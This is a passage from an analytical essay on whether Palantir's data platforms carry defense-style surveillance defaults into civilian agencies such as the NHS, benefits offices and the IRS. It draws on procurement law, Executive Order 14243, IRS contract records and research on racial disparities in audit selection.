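This mainly stops browsing. If the coordinator is curious about her neighbor's visits to a fertility clinic, she will find nothing, because the clinic's files aren't in the space. But if the neighbor is one of the patients awaiting discharge, she can still look him up. The restriction also makes auditing easier. In a system that controls access only by role, an auditor sees that a clerk opened a file at 3:15 and has to guess whether she had a reason. Here the auditor can compare the space's stated purpose with its contents, and fertility records in a space for planning discharges would immediately look wrong.

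Purpose-based access control can't stop a harmful purpose that the organization has approved. In the Reyes case, the benefits office might propose the purpose "confirm who lives with each claimant" and decide that a clinic's emergency contacts are necessary for it. The caseworker applies for access, sees Daniel's name and stops Maria's payment by mistake. Everyone has followed the procedure, and the log is complete. The control keeps the clinic file from the caseworker only if the office has already decided that she doesn't need it, and the office wants to find undeclared partners.

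The NHS has some checks above the level of the individual hospital. Each product needs approval from a national Data Governance Group, which NHS England chairs, and a new category of use requires consultation with patient and advisory groups. These checks make careless or eccentric uses harder, but they would be less effective against a use that NHS England wanted or the government had made lawful. NHS England says that no product on the platform holds immigration status, and that a request to add it would go through its governance process, which includes assessing whether the processing would be lawful.

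The closed spaces also need administrators, who may work for the vendor. In June 2026 the National Data Guardian, England's watchdog for patient data, asked NHS England for an explanation because the Guardian had not known that outside staff could reach identifiable records, according to Digital Health's *Data guardian seeks clarification on Palantir patient data access* (2026). In its *Response to the National Data Guardian's request for clarification*, NHS England concedes that its impact assessment wrongly described access as limited to its own staff, when three Palantir engineers had administrator rights over the part of the platform where identifiable data arrives. NHS England apologized and says it checks the logs monthly. It has also accepted advice to cap the number of outside administrators, according to Think Digital Partners' *NHS England expands external access to patient data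 platform amid transparency concerns* (2026). The mistake was the customer's, as Palantir's view would predict, but a customer that misdescribes who can see its records isn't fully in control of them.

### Is a configurable tool neutral?

The simplest defense of any supplier is that tools are neutral and their users supply the values. Palantir doesn't go quite that far. Its letter to EFF quotes its own code of conduct, which states that technology is "not ethically neutral, and can be used for good or harm." The second half of that sentence doesn't support the first. A hammer can also be used for good or harm, and people usually mention this to show that hammers are neutral. To say that a tool is not neutral, one has to claim that it makes some uses more likely than others.

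It can do this through cost. Suppose an office is considering three ways to join its records with another department's, which would save it 300, 60 and 15 days of work. It will go ahead with a join when

b > c + r,

where b is the days saved, c is the work of connecting the files and r is the work of getting permission. On the old systems c is 100 days, so even with no permission to seek, only the first join is worth the trouble. A new platform cuts c to 10, and now all three are. Nobody in the office has changed their mind about privacy. If managers then demand a written purpose and a proper review of the data, so that r rises to 20, the third join stops being worthwhile.

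Palantir promises a low c in its sales material. Its G-Cloud document describes Foundry as "a single source of truth comprised of all available data" and says that with a shared foundation "the cost of new data projects drops." An office that buys Foundry will probably join more data than it did before, even if it chooses every setting itself. The agency can counter this by raising r, which it largely controls, but a platform that speeds up requests and approvals lowers r as well. If permission takes two days, the third join becomes worth doing again, though there is now a good record of who approved it.

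Defenders can reply that all this is true of any database. A filing cabinet sorted by surname makes it easy to find one person and tedious to find everybody on Elm Street. Spreadsheets make it easy to copy a list of names and hard to get the copies back. The defenders are right, so the argument about which tasks software makes easy can't show anything about defense roots. Much of that ease seems to come from more routine work. In *Reflections on Palantir*, the former employee who writes as nabeelqu recalls that engineers did tedious jobs by hand at customers' sites, and colleagues then built tools to automate them, such as one for pulling in data from business software. Those tools became much of Foundry.

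But anyone who gives this reply also concedes that the software isn't neutral. If every database favors some choices, then some choices are still built into the product after the customer has set every option, and it matters how strongly a particular product favors joining records over keeping them separate.

Palantir's own conduct shows that a supplier can choose to set limits. According to its *Security Overview*, the company takes a "highly opinionated stance" on security and makes every customer of its managed cloud service use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Palantir could in principle take the same stance on other matters, by shipping every system with access closed or by refusing to connect a new source until someone has entered a purpose. It might answer that no sensible customer objects to stronger logins, whereas a limit on joining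 records would interfere with the work the customer bought the software for. That distinction is reasonable, but Palantir would be making a judgment about values by drawing it.

Palantir also chooses its customers. It told EFF that it regularly turns down work that doesn't fit its values. In a 2020 letter quoted by Amnesty International, it said it had declined contracts with the US border agency and with the deportation arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement because it shared concerns about serious human rights violations. By July 2025 it was writing that its recent work directly served the deportation arm's mission, and that walking away from contentious work doesn't lead to better outcomes. The company is also open about its politics. Fortune's *Palantir's filing to go public invokes patriotism and attacks Silicon Valley* (2020) quotes the words "We have chosen sides" from Karp's 2020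 letter, and Fortune (2026) describes a 22-point manifesto from Palantir that covers subjects well outside software, including the military draft.

The manifesto is poor evidence of how the software handles a benefits claim, since a company can hold strong opinions and still follow a customer's instructions. The 2020 refusals are better evidence. Palantir judged the human rights risks of a government program and acted on its judgment, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a contractor should not scrutinize the executive.

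Amnesty International agreed in its reply that Palantir should not set government policy, but argued that the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights require a company to use its influence to prevent abuses, and to consider leaving if it can't. In *As Palantir's Role in Government Grows*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights likewise accepts that joining data across agencies isn't a problem in itself, but holds that the company must still check what its customers do with the combined data. This seems the better position, because a supplier can leave the goals to elected officials and still be responsible for the tool it built and the customers it accepted.

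The best evidence that customers set the terms is that two of them ended up with nearly opposite ones. The FBI's system let other staff open a file unless someone remembered to restrict it, while the NHS framework keeps staff out until they apply. The comparison is rough because the systems date from different years and may not be the same product, and because the NHS framework is a set of written rules that hospitals may follow well or badly. NHS England also had data protection lawyers, advisory groups and a national watchdog to argue with. A small benefits office may have none of these, so an ordinary customer would probably decide less for itself than NHS England did.

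## The view that law and purchasing decide

Legal scholars who study government purchasing argue that the results depend on which records the law allows an agency to join and on what the agency specifies when it buys software. Even a small benefits office with no data protection lawyers decides how its software works, if only by leaving the decisions to somebody else. These scholars care less than Palantir's critics do about where a product came from. They are also not reassured by the claim that the customer is in control, since a customer that never wrote down what it wanted has had little control over the product.

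### Procurement as policy

*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) makes this argument about machine learning, software that works out its own rules from past data. When an American agency makes policy, it generally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons, and a court can throw out a policy that is "arbitrary and capricious". These requirements mostly don't apply to purchases. Federal law exempts contracts from the comment process, purchasing rules cover matters such as price and fair bidding, and generally only a disappointed bidder can challenge the choice.

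But designing a scoring system requires deciding what it should predict, whose records it should learn from and which kind of error is worse. Mulligan and Bamberger consider these policy decisions. If the agency hasn't specified them, the designer makes them without public input or explanation.

Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is a Wisconsin criminal case in which a court sentenced a defendant named Loomis after seeing a risk score from a commercial program called COMPAS. The federal government advised the US Supreme Court not to take up the case, arguing that it was unclear how the program accounted for gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had ever deliberated about gender, and they conclude that it left the matter to the vendor, Northpointe. Northpointe sold to courts and prisons, so a company can end up making policy without a military past.

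An older case is closer to Maria Reyes's. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several grocery stores that served East African Muslims from accepting food stamps, because a computer system had flagged their transactions as suspicious. Households were making large purchases minutes apart, often for round dollar amounts. These were innocent purchases by women without cars, who shopped in twos and threes, bought weeks' worth of halal meat at once and ordered it by the dollar instead of the pound. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that whoever chose one model of normal shopping for the whole country made a policy decision.

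The problem seems to be common. They cite a study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman requested records about six algorithmic programs that 42 agencies in 23 states were using. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied its algorithm and the details of its development. Most had no record of what problem the program was supposed to address or how to measure its success. Officials may have discussed these things without taking notes, but their successors can't use those discussions to check the system.

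Much of what an agency does with Palantir's software is simpler than machine learning, such as joining two files or writing a rule. The argument still applies, because even an ordinary delivery term can set policy. Suppose the invented benefits office, with its 1,000,000 claims and 2,000 frauds, buys a system that must give investigators a list of 3,000 names. Whoever wrote that number into the contract was probably thinking about staffing, but it guarantees that at least 1,000 of the flags will be wrong, even if the software ranks every claim perfectly.

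Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to handle such choices as policymaking, with published reasons, expert advice and software that shows its users which value judgments it contains. They don't ask for this with every technology purchase, according to The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*. Cary Coglianese and Erik Lampmann, in a 2021 article reviewed in Jotwell, propose using the contract to hold somebody responsible. Using the contract is quicker than a public comment process, but it works only if somebody reads and enforces it.

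An agency that publishes its fraud cut-off also shows fraudsters how to stay under it, and some officials resisted records requests for that reason. The IRS has classed its predictive modeling as "internal enforcement policy" that needs no public feedback. An agency could answer much of this objection by publishing the error rate it will tolerate and keeping the scoring formula secret.

### The order against information silos

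President Donald Trump's *Executive Order 14243* (White House, 2025), signed on March 20, 2025, requires agency heads to give officials whom they or the president designate "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems, to find waste, fraud and abuse. They must also allow those records to be shared and combined within and between agencies. They had 30 days to rescind or modify guidance that prevented this, and to report on regulations they might loosen, including the Privacy Act notices that describe each set of records. Trump also directed them to secure "unfettered access" to data from every state program that receives federal money, even where a third party stores it. States run food assistance partly on federal money, so the order would cover an application like Maria's.

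Trump's order left the statutes in place but added no new safeguards. Its main directives apply only "to the maximum extent consistent with law", and a president can't repeal a statute by order anyway. The sharing provisions exclude classified records. The order's stated purpose of finding waste, fraud and abuse limits it somewhat, but that purpose could cover nearly any benefits file. The order doesn't use the word "privacy" and, as is usual for such orders, gives nobody a right to sue under it.

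How much protection remains therefore depends on the statute. Tax returns keep much of their protection because only Congress can widen the exceptions in section 6103. Agencies have more discretion under the Privacy Act because they write their own notices of routine use, and they now have instructions to look for notices they could change. The loss of internal guidance may matter as much. An agency may have omitted a contract limit on joining data because its guidance already contained one. If it withdraws that guidance, the limit disappears without any change to the contract.

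The order's official purpose is to catch overpayments and stop agencies duplicating work, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presents it as a measure against waste. POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, argues that the order goes against good data security practice and serves deportation at the expense of privacy. A bill before the U.S. Congress, *H.R. 6749* (2025), would write the order into statute, making it harder for a later president to reverse. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

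### The "mega-database" dispute

The order doesn't mention Palantir, but *Trump Taps Palantir to Compile Data on Americans* (Frenkel and Krolik, New York Times, May 30, 2025) reported that officials had turned to the company to carry out its plan. Palantir had received more than $113 million from the federal government since Trump took office that January, under both old and new contracts. At least four agencies had Foundry. Six government officials and Palantir employees said the company was also talking to the Social Security Administration and the IRS about buying its technology. The IRS had been a customer for years, so those talks presumably concerned wider use. Officials told the reporters that spreading Foundry across agencies would make it easy to merge their information, but that doesn't show the government had done so.

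Ten Democrats in Congress, led by Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, went further in a June 17 letter to Alex Karp, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025). They warned of a searchable "mega-database" of tax returns and other records, and called the prospect "a surveillance nightmare". Besides section 6103 and the Privacy Act, they cited section 7213A of the tax code, which makes it unlawful for an official to look at a return without an authorized purpose, even if the official discloses nothing. They asked Palantir seven questions, including whether it had a "red line" at which it would end its work for the government.

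The letter is weak evidence that such a database existed, because the lawmakers took their account of it from press reports. They wrote that the project "blatantly violates" the Privacy Act while they were still asking Palantir for a list of its contracts.

Palantir replied the same day that it "is not building a master database" and was neither conducting nor enabling mass surveillance of Americans. Nextgov's *Democrats press Palantir about reported creation of IRS ‘mega-database’* (2025) also quotes a blog post in which the company denied that it could "proactively share data across federal government sources". According to The Intercept (2025), Karp told CNBC that the Times report was "ridiculous shit".

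Palantir's denial is narrow. In its 2026 letter to EFF, the company denied facilitating "widespread and unfettered data sharing", but it accepted that it helps departments share data where agreements and the Privacy Act permit. It also wrote that a master database would run into many "legislative, policy, and procedural restrictions" on the government. A year earlier, Trump had told agencies to rescind policy restrictions of that kind.

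People who think that law decides will find the paperwork more useful than the argument about one database. If a benefits agency lawfully joins its files to another department's, there should be a published notice and, usually, a matching agreement that states the purpose. If these documents don't exist, the join is probably illegal, whichever company's software performs it.

### Suppliers that help to write the rules

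Vendors can influence the laws and purchasing decisions that are supposed to govern them. Palantir spent $2.08 million on its own lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, up from $1.64 million a year earlier, according to Legis1. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, counts over $2 million more spent on thirteen outside lobbying firms in the first half of 2026. One of Palantir's outside lobbyists told NOTUS that people in Washington had been "reading a kind of half story" about the company. In November, as Democrats prepared to take control of Congress, Palantir hired the former Democratic senator Jon Tester to improve its image, according to *Palantir hires a former Democratic senator as it faces scrutiny* (Garrett, 2026). Tester calls the arrangement an advisory agreement (EconoTimes, *Jon Tester Says He Has Palantir Advisory Deal*, 2026).

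Much of Palantir's declared lobbying concerns the armed forces. One disclosure to the U.S. Senate covers army intelligence and air force data in the 2026 defense bill, along with a House bill on streamlining procurement. Another filing, which Quiver Quantitative quotes, includes "VA Data Management", presumably at the Department of Veterans Affairs. These filings do not show that Palantir helped to bring about the March 2025 order. On purchasing, Mulligan and Bamberger ask for more process, whereas Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told senators in January 2025 that attempts to "put process" around innovation destroy companies' ability to innovate.

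Former employees inside government may matter more than lobbyists. Nextgov reports that several members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting group, had worked at Palantir, as had the federal chief information officer. According to press reports that the lawmakers cited, DOGE chose Palantir's products for the IRS project. *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) describes a Pentagon memo that orders agencies to find uses for Palantir's software and leaves out the justifications that sole-source awards require. The Pentagon isn't a civilian buyer, but the case shows how a buyer can choose a supplier before identifying a need.

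Lobbying can also fail. Palantir tried hard to sell to the Swiss government, which didn't want the product, and then sued the magazine that reported this. A Zurich court rejected 22 of Palantir's 23 claims, according to Techdirt.

When lobbying works, it works by changing laws and purchases, so the objection supports the view that law and purchasing decide. But it is still a reason to doubt that governments will write strict rules for a supplier with allies among their officials.

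### Buyers that can't write the specification

Lack of skill is a harder problem. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven American cities. Five of the seven couldn't develop AI tools themselves. The researchers found that vendors know much more about the products than the cities do, and that cities have little leverage over the vendors. The sample was recruited through personal contacts and leans toward large cities, so small towns are probably worse off. A city without in-house skill will presumably start from the vendor's own description of the product, which then becomes the specification without anybody intending it.

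Governments sometimes acquire software without a specification. Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025), in *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, explain that the New Orleans city council hadn't known about Palantir's project there because the software was a gift, and the city's checks, including council approval, applied only to purchases. Elsewhere, employees buy cheap tools with a government purchasing card, and vendors add AI features to existing contracts without telling the staff. The researchers conclude that most of the available guidance on responsible AI purchasing doesn't apply to most of the AI that cities acquire.

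Mulligan and Bamberger anticipated this problem and proposed that shared teams of government technologists, modeled on the US Digital Service and 18F, lend agencies the skills they lack. That part of their plan has held up poorly because in 2025 the Trump administration turned the Digital Service into the home of DOGE and closed 18F. Some cities do something similar on a smaller scale by having one group of IT reviewers check every software acquisition. Standard government rules for buying AI could also spare small offices from writing their own from scratch.

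The shortage of skill is a bigger problem for this view than lobbying is, at least if the view is meant as practical advice to agencies. A good specification may well decide how a system behaves, but many agencies can't write one. Where they can't, the vendor's defaults stay in place, much as Palantir's critics fear. But the cause would be the agency's lack of skill, and a vendor that had never worked for a spy agency would benefit in the same way.

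### Where the three views part

Three groups disagree on five questions: critics who think defense defaults carry over, companies and agencies that think the customer sets the values, and scholars who think law and purchasing decide the outcome.

1. Is it the same product? The critics need the civilian software to share more with the intelligence software than general machinery for handling data. Palantir accepts that armies and hospitals both use Foundry and sees no harm in it. For Mulligan and Bamberger it hardly matters, since an agency has to specify its choices whoever wrote the code.
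2. Does data cross from one purpose to another? Nobody denies that some of it does. Palantir relies on customers' permissions and sharing agreements to keep it within bounds, and legal scholars rely on statutes and notices. The critics doubt that any of these will stop a government that badly wants the data.
3. Does the builder's background predict harm? Only the critics need the answer to be yes. The food-stamp and COMPAS cases suggest that a military past isn't necessary for harm, but they can't show whether it makes harm more likely. That takes a comparison of similar systems from different kinds of supplier.
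4. Do contracts bind? Palantir's description of itself as a mere processor assumes that they do, and anyone who hopes to govern software through purchasing depends on it even more. Giulia Cusenza, who presented a study of American states' AI contracts at a Law and Technology Workshop (2025), thinks researchers have largely overlooked the question.
5. Can buyers check the system and leave the supplier? If they can, an agency that inherits a bad default can find it and change it, or go elsewhere. An agency that can't do either has to trust the vendor, even if the contract names the agency as the one in charge.

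## Is it the same product? The evidence from the US tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service buys Palantir's software for both criminal investigators and staff who process tax returns, so it is a better place than most to see whether the two groups get the same product. The investigators pursue money launderers and tax fraudsters, and their work would resemble intelligence analysis with any supplier. Civil staff check refunds and choose returns to audit, and most of the taxpayers they deal with have committed no crime. If design habits from defense work carry over into civilian government, they should show up in the civil software or in the interface that Palantir began building in 2025 to open the agency's data to other programs.

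### What the IRS bought

The IRS made these purchases through two agreements that set the terms once and let its offices place orders as needed. HigherGov lists both agreements and all the orders below except the one for ontology mapping, which appears in *IRS extends Palantir contract to finalize Data Ontology Mapping of IRS Infrastructure* on OrangeSlices AI, a trade site for government contractors.

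| Start | Purchase | Value | Type of award | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2018 | Seven-year agreement for Lead and Case Analytics | $142.2 million committed by summer 2025 | Competition, three bids | HigherGov |
| Jan. 2025 | Selection and Analytic Platform, eight months | $11.8 million, up from $7.9 million | Order under the 2018 agreement | HigherGov |
| Jan. 2025 | Pilot for choosing cases, six months | $1.8 million | Order under the 2018 agreement | HigherGov |
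| April 2025 | Ontology mapping, three months | $1.5 million | Sole source, under the 2018 agreement | OrangeSlices AI |
| July 2025 | "Compliance 2.0 / Case Selection", three months | $2.4 million | Order under the 2018 agreement | HigherGov |
| Sept. 2025 | New agreement, two and a half years | Up to $100 million, $49.8 million committed by March 2026 | One bid | HigherGov |
| Sept. 2025 | Unified data interface, one year | $14.2 million | Order under the 2025 agreement | HigherGov |
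| Sept. 2025 | Support for Lead and Case Analytics, one year | $8.5 million | Order under the 2025 agreement | HigherGov |
| Sept. 2025 | Case management for criminal investigators, one year | $6.6 million | Order under the 2025 agreement | HigherGov |
| Sept. 2025 | Management of the agency's own purchasing, one year | $4.5 million | Order under the 2025 agreement | HigherGov |
| March 2026 | Selection and Analytic Platform, three months | $2.3 million | Order under the 2025 agreement | HigherGov |

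The Intercept puts the payments for Lead and Case Analytics at more than $130 million. The $142.2 million figure differs because it includes about $17.5 million for the four later orders under the same agreement, which paid for fraud searches, case selection and data mapping. The five orders listed under the 2025 agreement total $36 million, so the IRS must have placed others worth nearly $14 million. The end dates in these records have all passed, but the IRS has presumably renewed what it still uses, since the agreement allows new orders until March 2028.

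The only real competition for these purchases took place in 2018, when three suppliers bid, though HigherGov labels nearly all of them "full and open competition". Once Palantir had won, the IRS could order from it without asking other suppliers, and only Palantir bid for the 2025 agreement. The IRS's *Limited Sources Justification (LSJ)* (2025), a notice explaining why the agency didn't look more widely, cites the rule that lets an agency place a follow-on order if suppliers competed for the original. So a competition to equip detectives was still the legal basis for buying from Palantir seven years later, when the purchases included a system for the agency's purchasing department.

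The scope also grew, from software for analyzing leads and cases in the 2018 agreement to everything on Palantir's federal price list in the 2025 one, for use "across IRS and IRS-CI" (Criminal Investigation). Yet the IRS described the software it wanted largely in terms of criminal investigation. It asked for a system that could escalate leads into cases, track seized assets and perform "data deconfliction", which in police work means checking that two teams aren't unknowingly pursuing the same person. It also asked for strict access controls and audit trails. An office that orders software for civil audits under this agreement is using a description written mainly with criminal investigators in mind. That is a more concrete way for design defaults to carry over than shared code is, although the IRS, not Palantir, issued the description.

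### How Lead and Case Analytics works

Lead and Case Analytics, the criminal investigators' system, combines Gotham with Foundry. The contract papers describe a tool that joins tax, bank and Treasury records so that investigators can search them and draw "connections from millions of records with thousands of links".

In a hypothetical case, an agent suspects that the owner of a car wash is laundering money. The owner's tax return lists $90,000 in business income, but the bank statements show $700,000 in deposits. The deposits come from four accounts, and the software links each account to the person who opened it. It then draws a dated line between two people for each call, text or email they exchanged, so the agent can see that the owner phoned one account holder an hour before every large deposit.

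Internet addresses add another kind of link. According to papers quoted by The Intercept, analyzing these addresses helps agents "Identify suspects more easily" and "Establish (new) relationships among actors." Presumably, if two people log in to their accounts from the same address, the software shows a possible connection that doesn't appear in phone records. The papers also describe a collection of cryptocurrency wallets that agents identified on seized servers. If one of the four account holders owns such a wallet, the agent has a new lead.

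Some of these lines will be misleading. A family, an office or everyone in a café can share one internet address, just as Maria Reyes and Daniel Ortiz shared a street address on out-of-date records. A false link can draw an innocent person into a criminal investigation, but a prosecutor and a court have to look at the evidence before anyone goes to prison, whereas a benefits office can stop a payment without review by a prosecutor or a court.

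Mapping who calls whom is normal in a money-laundering case, so the criminal division's system is weak evidence of whether a vendor's design defaults carry over to offices that never asked for them. The software also doesn't determine whom the agents pursue. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that the criminal division was turning toward "left-leaning groups" while scaling back its pursuit of tax cheats. If so, officials changed the purpose of a system in use since 2018.

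There is also a reasonable case for buying it. In 404 Media's *Here is the Contract for Palantir’s Super API for the IRS*, which draws on documents the site got through a records request, the criminal division describes storing evidence and memos in Windows folders on agents' own computers, or in shared folders that field offices backed up from time to time. It kept physical evidence in locked cabinets and storage rooms. The division had no central place to track leads or share a file with prosecutors. The $6.6 million case management order is meant to fix this by extending Lead and Case Analytics so that an agent can go from a lead to a case in one system, which will probably be safer than keeping files in folders on a laptop.

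The agency's November 2024 privacy assessment of Lead and Case Analytics is much less reassuring. The IRS answered "Not applicable" when asked to describe any privacy or civil liberties risks that needed resolving, and again when asked how people could see or correct their information. Six years after the first agreement, it had not yet settled how long to keep the records. Managers do approve each user's access according to the person's role and need to know, but the contractor owns and operates the system. In its summary, the IRS also wrote that the technology will let "organizations" reach all their data from a single workspace, wording that seems to have been copied from marketing material.

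The assessment also lists only one incoming source, CIDW, presumably the criminal division's data warehouse, while the contract papers mention many more. Both can be accurate if the warehouse collects records from those sources and passes them on. In that case, the IRS joined some of the data before Palantir's software received it.

### From fraud searches to choosing audits

The Selection and Analytic Platform (SNAP, unrelated to the federal food-assistance program) is the more useful test because civil staff use it as well. In May 2020, the IRS (2020) listed it as a new system still in development. In a second assessment, the IRS (2023) said the platform had replaced the reporting tool of an older fraud-detection system. Its users came from Criminal Investigation and from Wage and Investment, the division that dealt with ordinary individual taxpayers.

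In 2023 those users searched by hand for fraud that the agency's own models and filters had missed. They could start from one suspicious return and look for related ones, such as dozens filed by a gang in stolen names. They also looked for new kinds of fraud and checked the quality of earlier decisions. So a civil division was already using Palantir's software to trace connections from a single lead, on the same platform as the detectives. This is what one would expect if the critics are right.

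But the IRS had limited the platform in several ways. It drew its data from a single IRS system, the Return Review Program, and received none directly from other agencies. Ordinary users could read records but not change them. Palantir's developers could change data, but the platform logged their access and sent the logs to an IRS security team. The IRS also wrote that the platform used no artificial intelligence and did not perform "expansive data mining".

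In that assessment, the IRS answered "No" when asked whether the system can "identify, locate, and monitor" people. That is hard to accept, because the platform held the names, home addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses of more than a million people, and staff used it to work out who was behind false returns. The answer is defensible only if a system must do all three to count.

The purchases of 2025 and 2026 suggest a broader use. In January 2025 the IRS ordered a pilot for "workload identification" and case selection, and the record lists the criminal division as the paying office. Six months later the agency's technology office ordered "Compliance 2.0 / Case Selection", apparently a continuation. By March 2026 it was buying the Selection and Analytic Platform for "fraud detection & compliance analytics", and compliance covers much more than fraud. FindLaw's summary of WIRED's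 report describes the platform, then in a pilot, as an AI tool for finding the highest-value cases to audit. In *You Do Not Hate The IRS Enough*, a newsletter piece based on leaked documents and the agency's budget request, Klippenstein writes that both investigators and auditors use the platform for "near real-time data analysis", and quotes one document's goal of "minimal human contact".

If these accounts are right, a platform that staff used to search for fraud in 2023 was helping to decide whom to audit three years later. That can fairly be called function creep, but it is less clear that it came from Palantir's past. The IRS had used software to pick returns for audit long before, and according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), its algorithm has historically predicted which taxpayers had misreported. Tax agencies rank people by suspicion because they can't audit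 everybody. Palantir could add more records to rank them on and a quicker way to go from one return to the next.

IRS officials insist that employees will still decide potential fraud cases. Bracken (2026), in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, reports a talk by Jim Clifford, who runs the agency's return integrity work. Machine-learning models flag anomalies in tax returns, and the agency compares the flagged returns with other data to see whether fraud is likely. Under a new pilot, an AI agent would then read the taxpayer's letters, summarize them and build a case for an employee to decide. Clifford didn't name a supplier. An employee who reads only the summary would be in roughly the same position as Maria's caseworker, because a letter explaining that a partner moved out in February helps the taxpayer only if the summary includes it.

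### One interface for the whole agency

The third purchase, a single application programming interface (API) for tax data, is the least like police work and may matter most. An API is a set of rules that lets one program request data from another. Programmers who want to build something with tax data now have to learn the quirks of each old IRS system. With a single API, they would learn one set of names, such as "taxpayer" and "refund", and use those to request data.

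The project started under the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). In April 2025, according to a WIRED account quoted in beSpacific's *Palantir Is Helping DOGE With a Massive IRS Data Project*, DOGE staff, several Palantir representatives and dozens of career IRS engineers spent three days at an event trying to build a single interface on top of all the agency's databases. The order for ontology mapping began on April 18, and the order for the full interface followed in September. According to documents obtained by 404 Media, the interface runs on Foundry and will make "IRS data easily accessible to any app".

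Nothing in this comes specifically from defense work. Large companies routinely build such interfaces, and a program that tells taxpayers where their refund is could use this one. However, according to OrangeSlices AI, the April order built on "incidental ontology mapping completed during the pilot". This was probably the pilot for choosing cases, the only one in the list of orders at the time. If so, the agency's general map of its data began as a by-product of a tool for picking people to investigate.

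That could affect what the map contains. Employees who choose cases want to know which returns share an address, a bank account or a preparer, so the engineers would create those links early, but employees who answer taxpayers' questions have little use for them. If both programs use the same map, an employee who opens a file to explain a late refund may also see the taxpayer's connections to strangers. That design habit would come from the IRS's own enforcement work, not from an army. This is a guess, since the map isn't public, but an agency could check it in an afternoon by listing the links and asking which office wanted each one.

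The interface also makes it easier to use tax data in new ways. Whether it protects taxpayers depends on who approves each program and how much data that program can request. These controls matter at the IRS, which gave immigration officers the last-known addresses of about 47,000 people (Hussein, 2026, *A watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal*). Clifford told the conference that he would like fewer legal limits on sharing data between agencies, arguing that the technology now makes it safe.

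### What should an audit tool look for?

Somebody has to decide what makes a case "highest-value." The best evidence on how much this decision matters comes from the IRS's own algorithm for choosing which low-income workers to audit, which has no connection to Palantir.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014. Two of the researchers worked at the IRS and the Treasury. They wanted to compare the audit rates of Black and other taxpayers, but the IRS doesn't record race, so they had to estimate it from each person's first name, surname and neighborhood. The standard formula is

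P(Black | surname, first name, place) ∝ P(Black | surname) × P(first name | Black) × P(place | Black),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". It assumes that, among people of the same race, names and neighborhoods are unrelated. That isn't quite true, and the result is only a probability.

The researchers therefore calculated a range for the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers, instead of a single figure. One method counts a person with a 70 percent probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one, which blurs the groups and tends to make the gap look too small. Another fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability rises from 0 to 1, and tends to make the gap look too big. The true gap lies between the two estimates if the errors run in certain directions. To check that they do, the researchers matched some returns to records in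 which people had stated their own race.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points at a time when it audited only 0.54 percent of all returns. Many of these audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers through the tax system. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but that explains only part of the gap. Among people who claimed it, the IRS still audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others.

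The software had no data on race, and differences in underreporting didn't explain the gap, which Elzayn and colleagues found at every level of underreported tax. To find the cause, they needed to know what audits would have found among people the IRS had not chosen, so they used nearly 72,000 audits of taxpayers the agency had picked at random for research. These let them build their own selection algorithms and change one thing at a time.

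The prediction target, the quantity the algorithm tries to predict, mattered most. The IRS has said publicly that its main program for auditing these claimants looks for overclaimed refundable credits (credits the government pays even to people who owe no tax). The researchers' algorithm selected Black claimants at higher rates than other claimants when it predicted overclaimed refundable credits, but at lower rates when it predicted all underreported tax.

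Two invented claimants show how this can happen. A warehouse worker claims credits for a nephew who lived with her for only five months of the year, so she has overclaimed by $3,500. A roofer hides most of his cash income, which makes him look poor enough for the credit. He has overclaimed $2,000 in credits and also owes $9,000 in tax. The model estimates an 80 percent chance that the worker made an error and a 50 percent chance that the roofer did. Auditing her takes 5 hours and auditing him takes 30, and the IRS has time to audit only one of them.

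| Prediction target | Warehouse worker | Roofer | Who faces the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any error | 80% | 50% | Worker |
| Expected overclaimed credits | $2,800 | $1,000 | Worker |
| Expected underreporting of every kind | $2,800 | $5,500 | Roofer |
| Expected underreporting per hour of work | $560 | $183 | Worker |

Three of the four targets can select the warehouse worker even if nobody in the office dislikes warehouse workers. In the real data, the claimants who underreported most tended to have business income, like the roofer, and were disproportionately not Black. Returns from Black claimants appeared more likely to break the rules about which children count.

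Defenders of focusing audits on the credit have some good points. The government is paying this money out, and the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* notes that the share paid to the wrong people or in the wrong amount rose from 24 percent in 2020 to 32 percent in 2022, though many of the errors are honest mistakes. These audits are also cheap, because they take about five hours each and the IRS does most of them by mail. Elzayn and colleagues accept that their alternative would cost more per audit, though it would also detect more unpaid tax. Across the tax system, however, a low cost per audit does not guarantee a higher return. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that another dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, against $5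 for the lower half.

The target didn't fully explain the gap, which was larger than the difference in overclaimed credits would imply. The researchers offer suggestive evidence that the data caused the rest. The IRS checks claims about children against records such as custody files, which may predict errors less well for some families than for others. The researchers think the agency could narrow the gap this way without missing many more overclaims.

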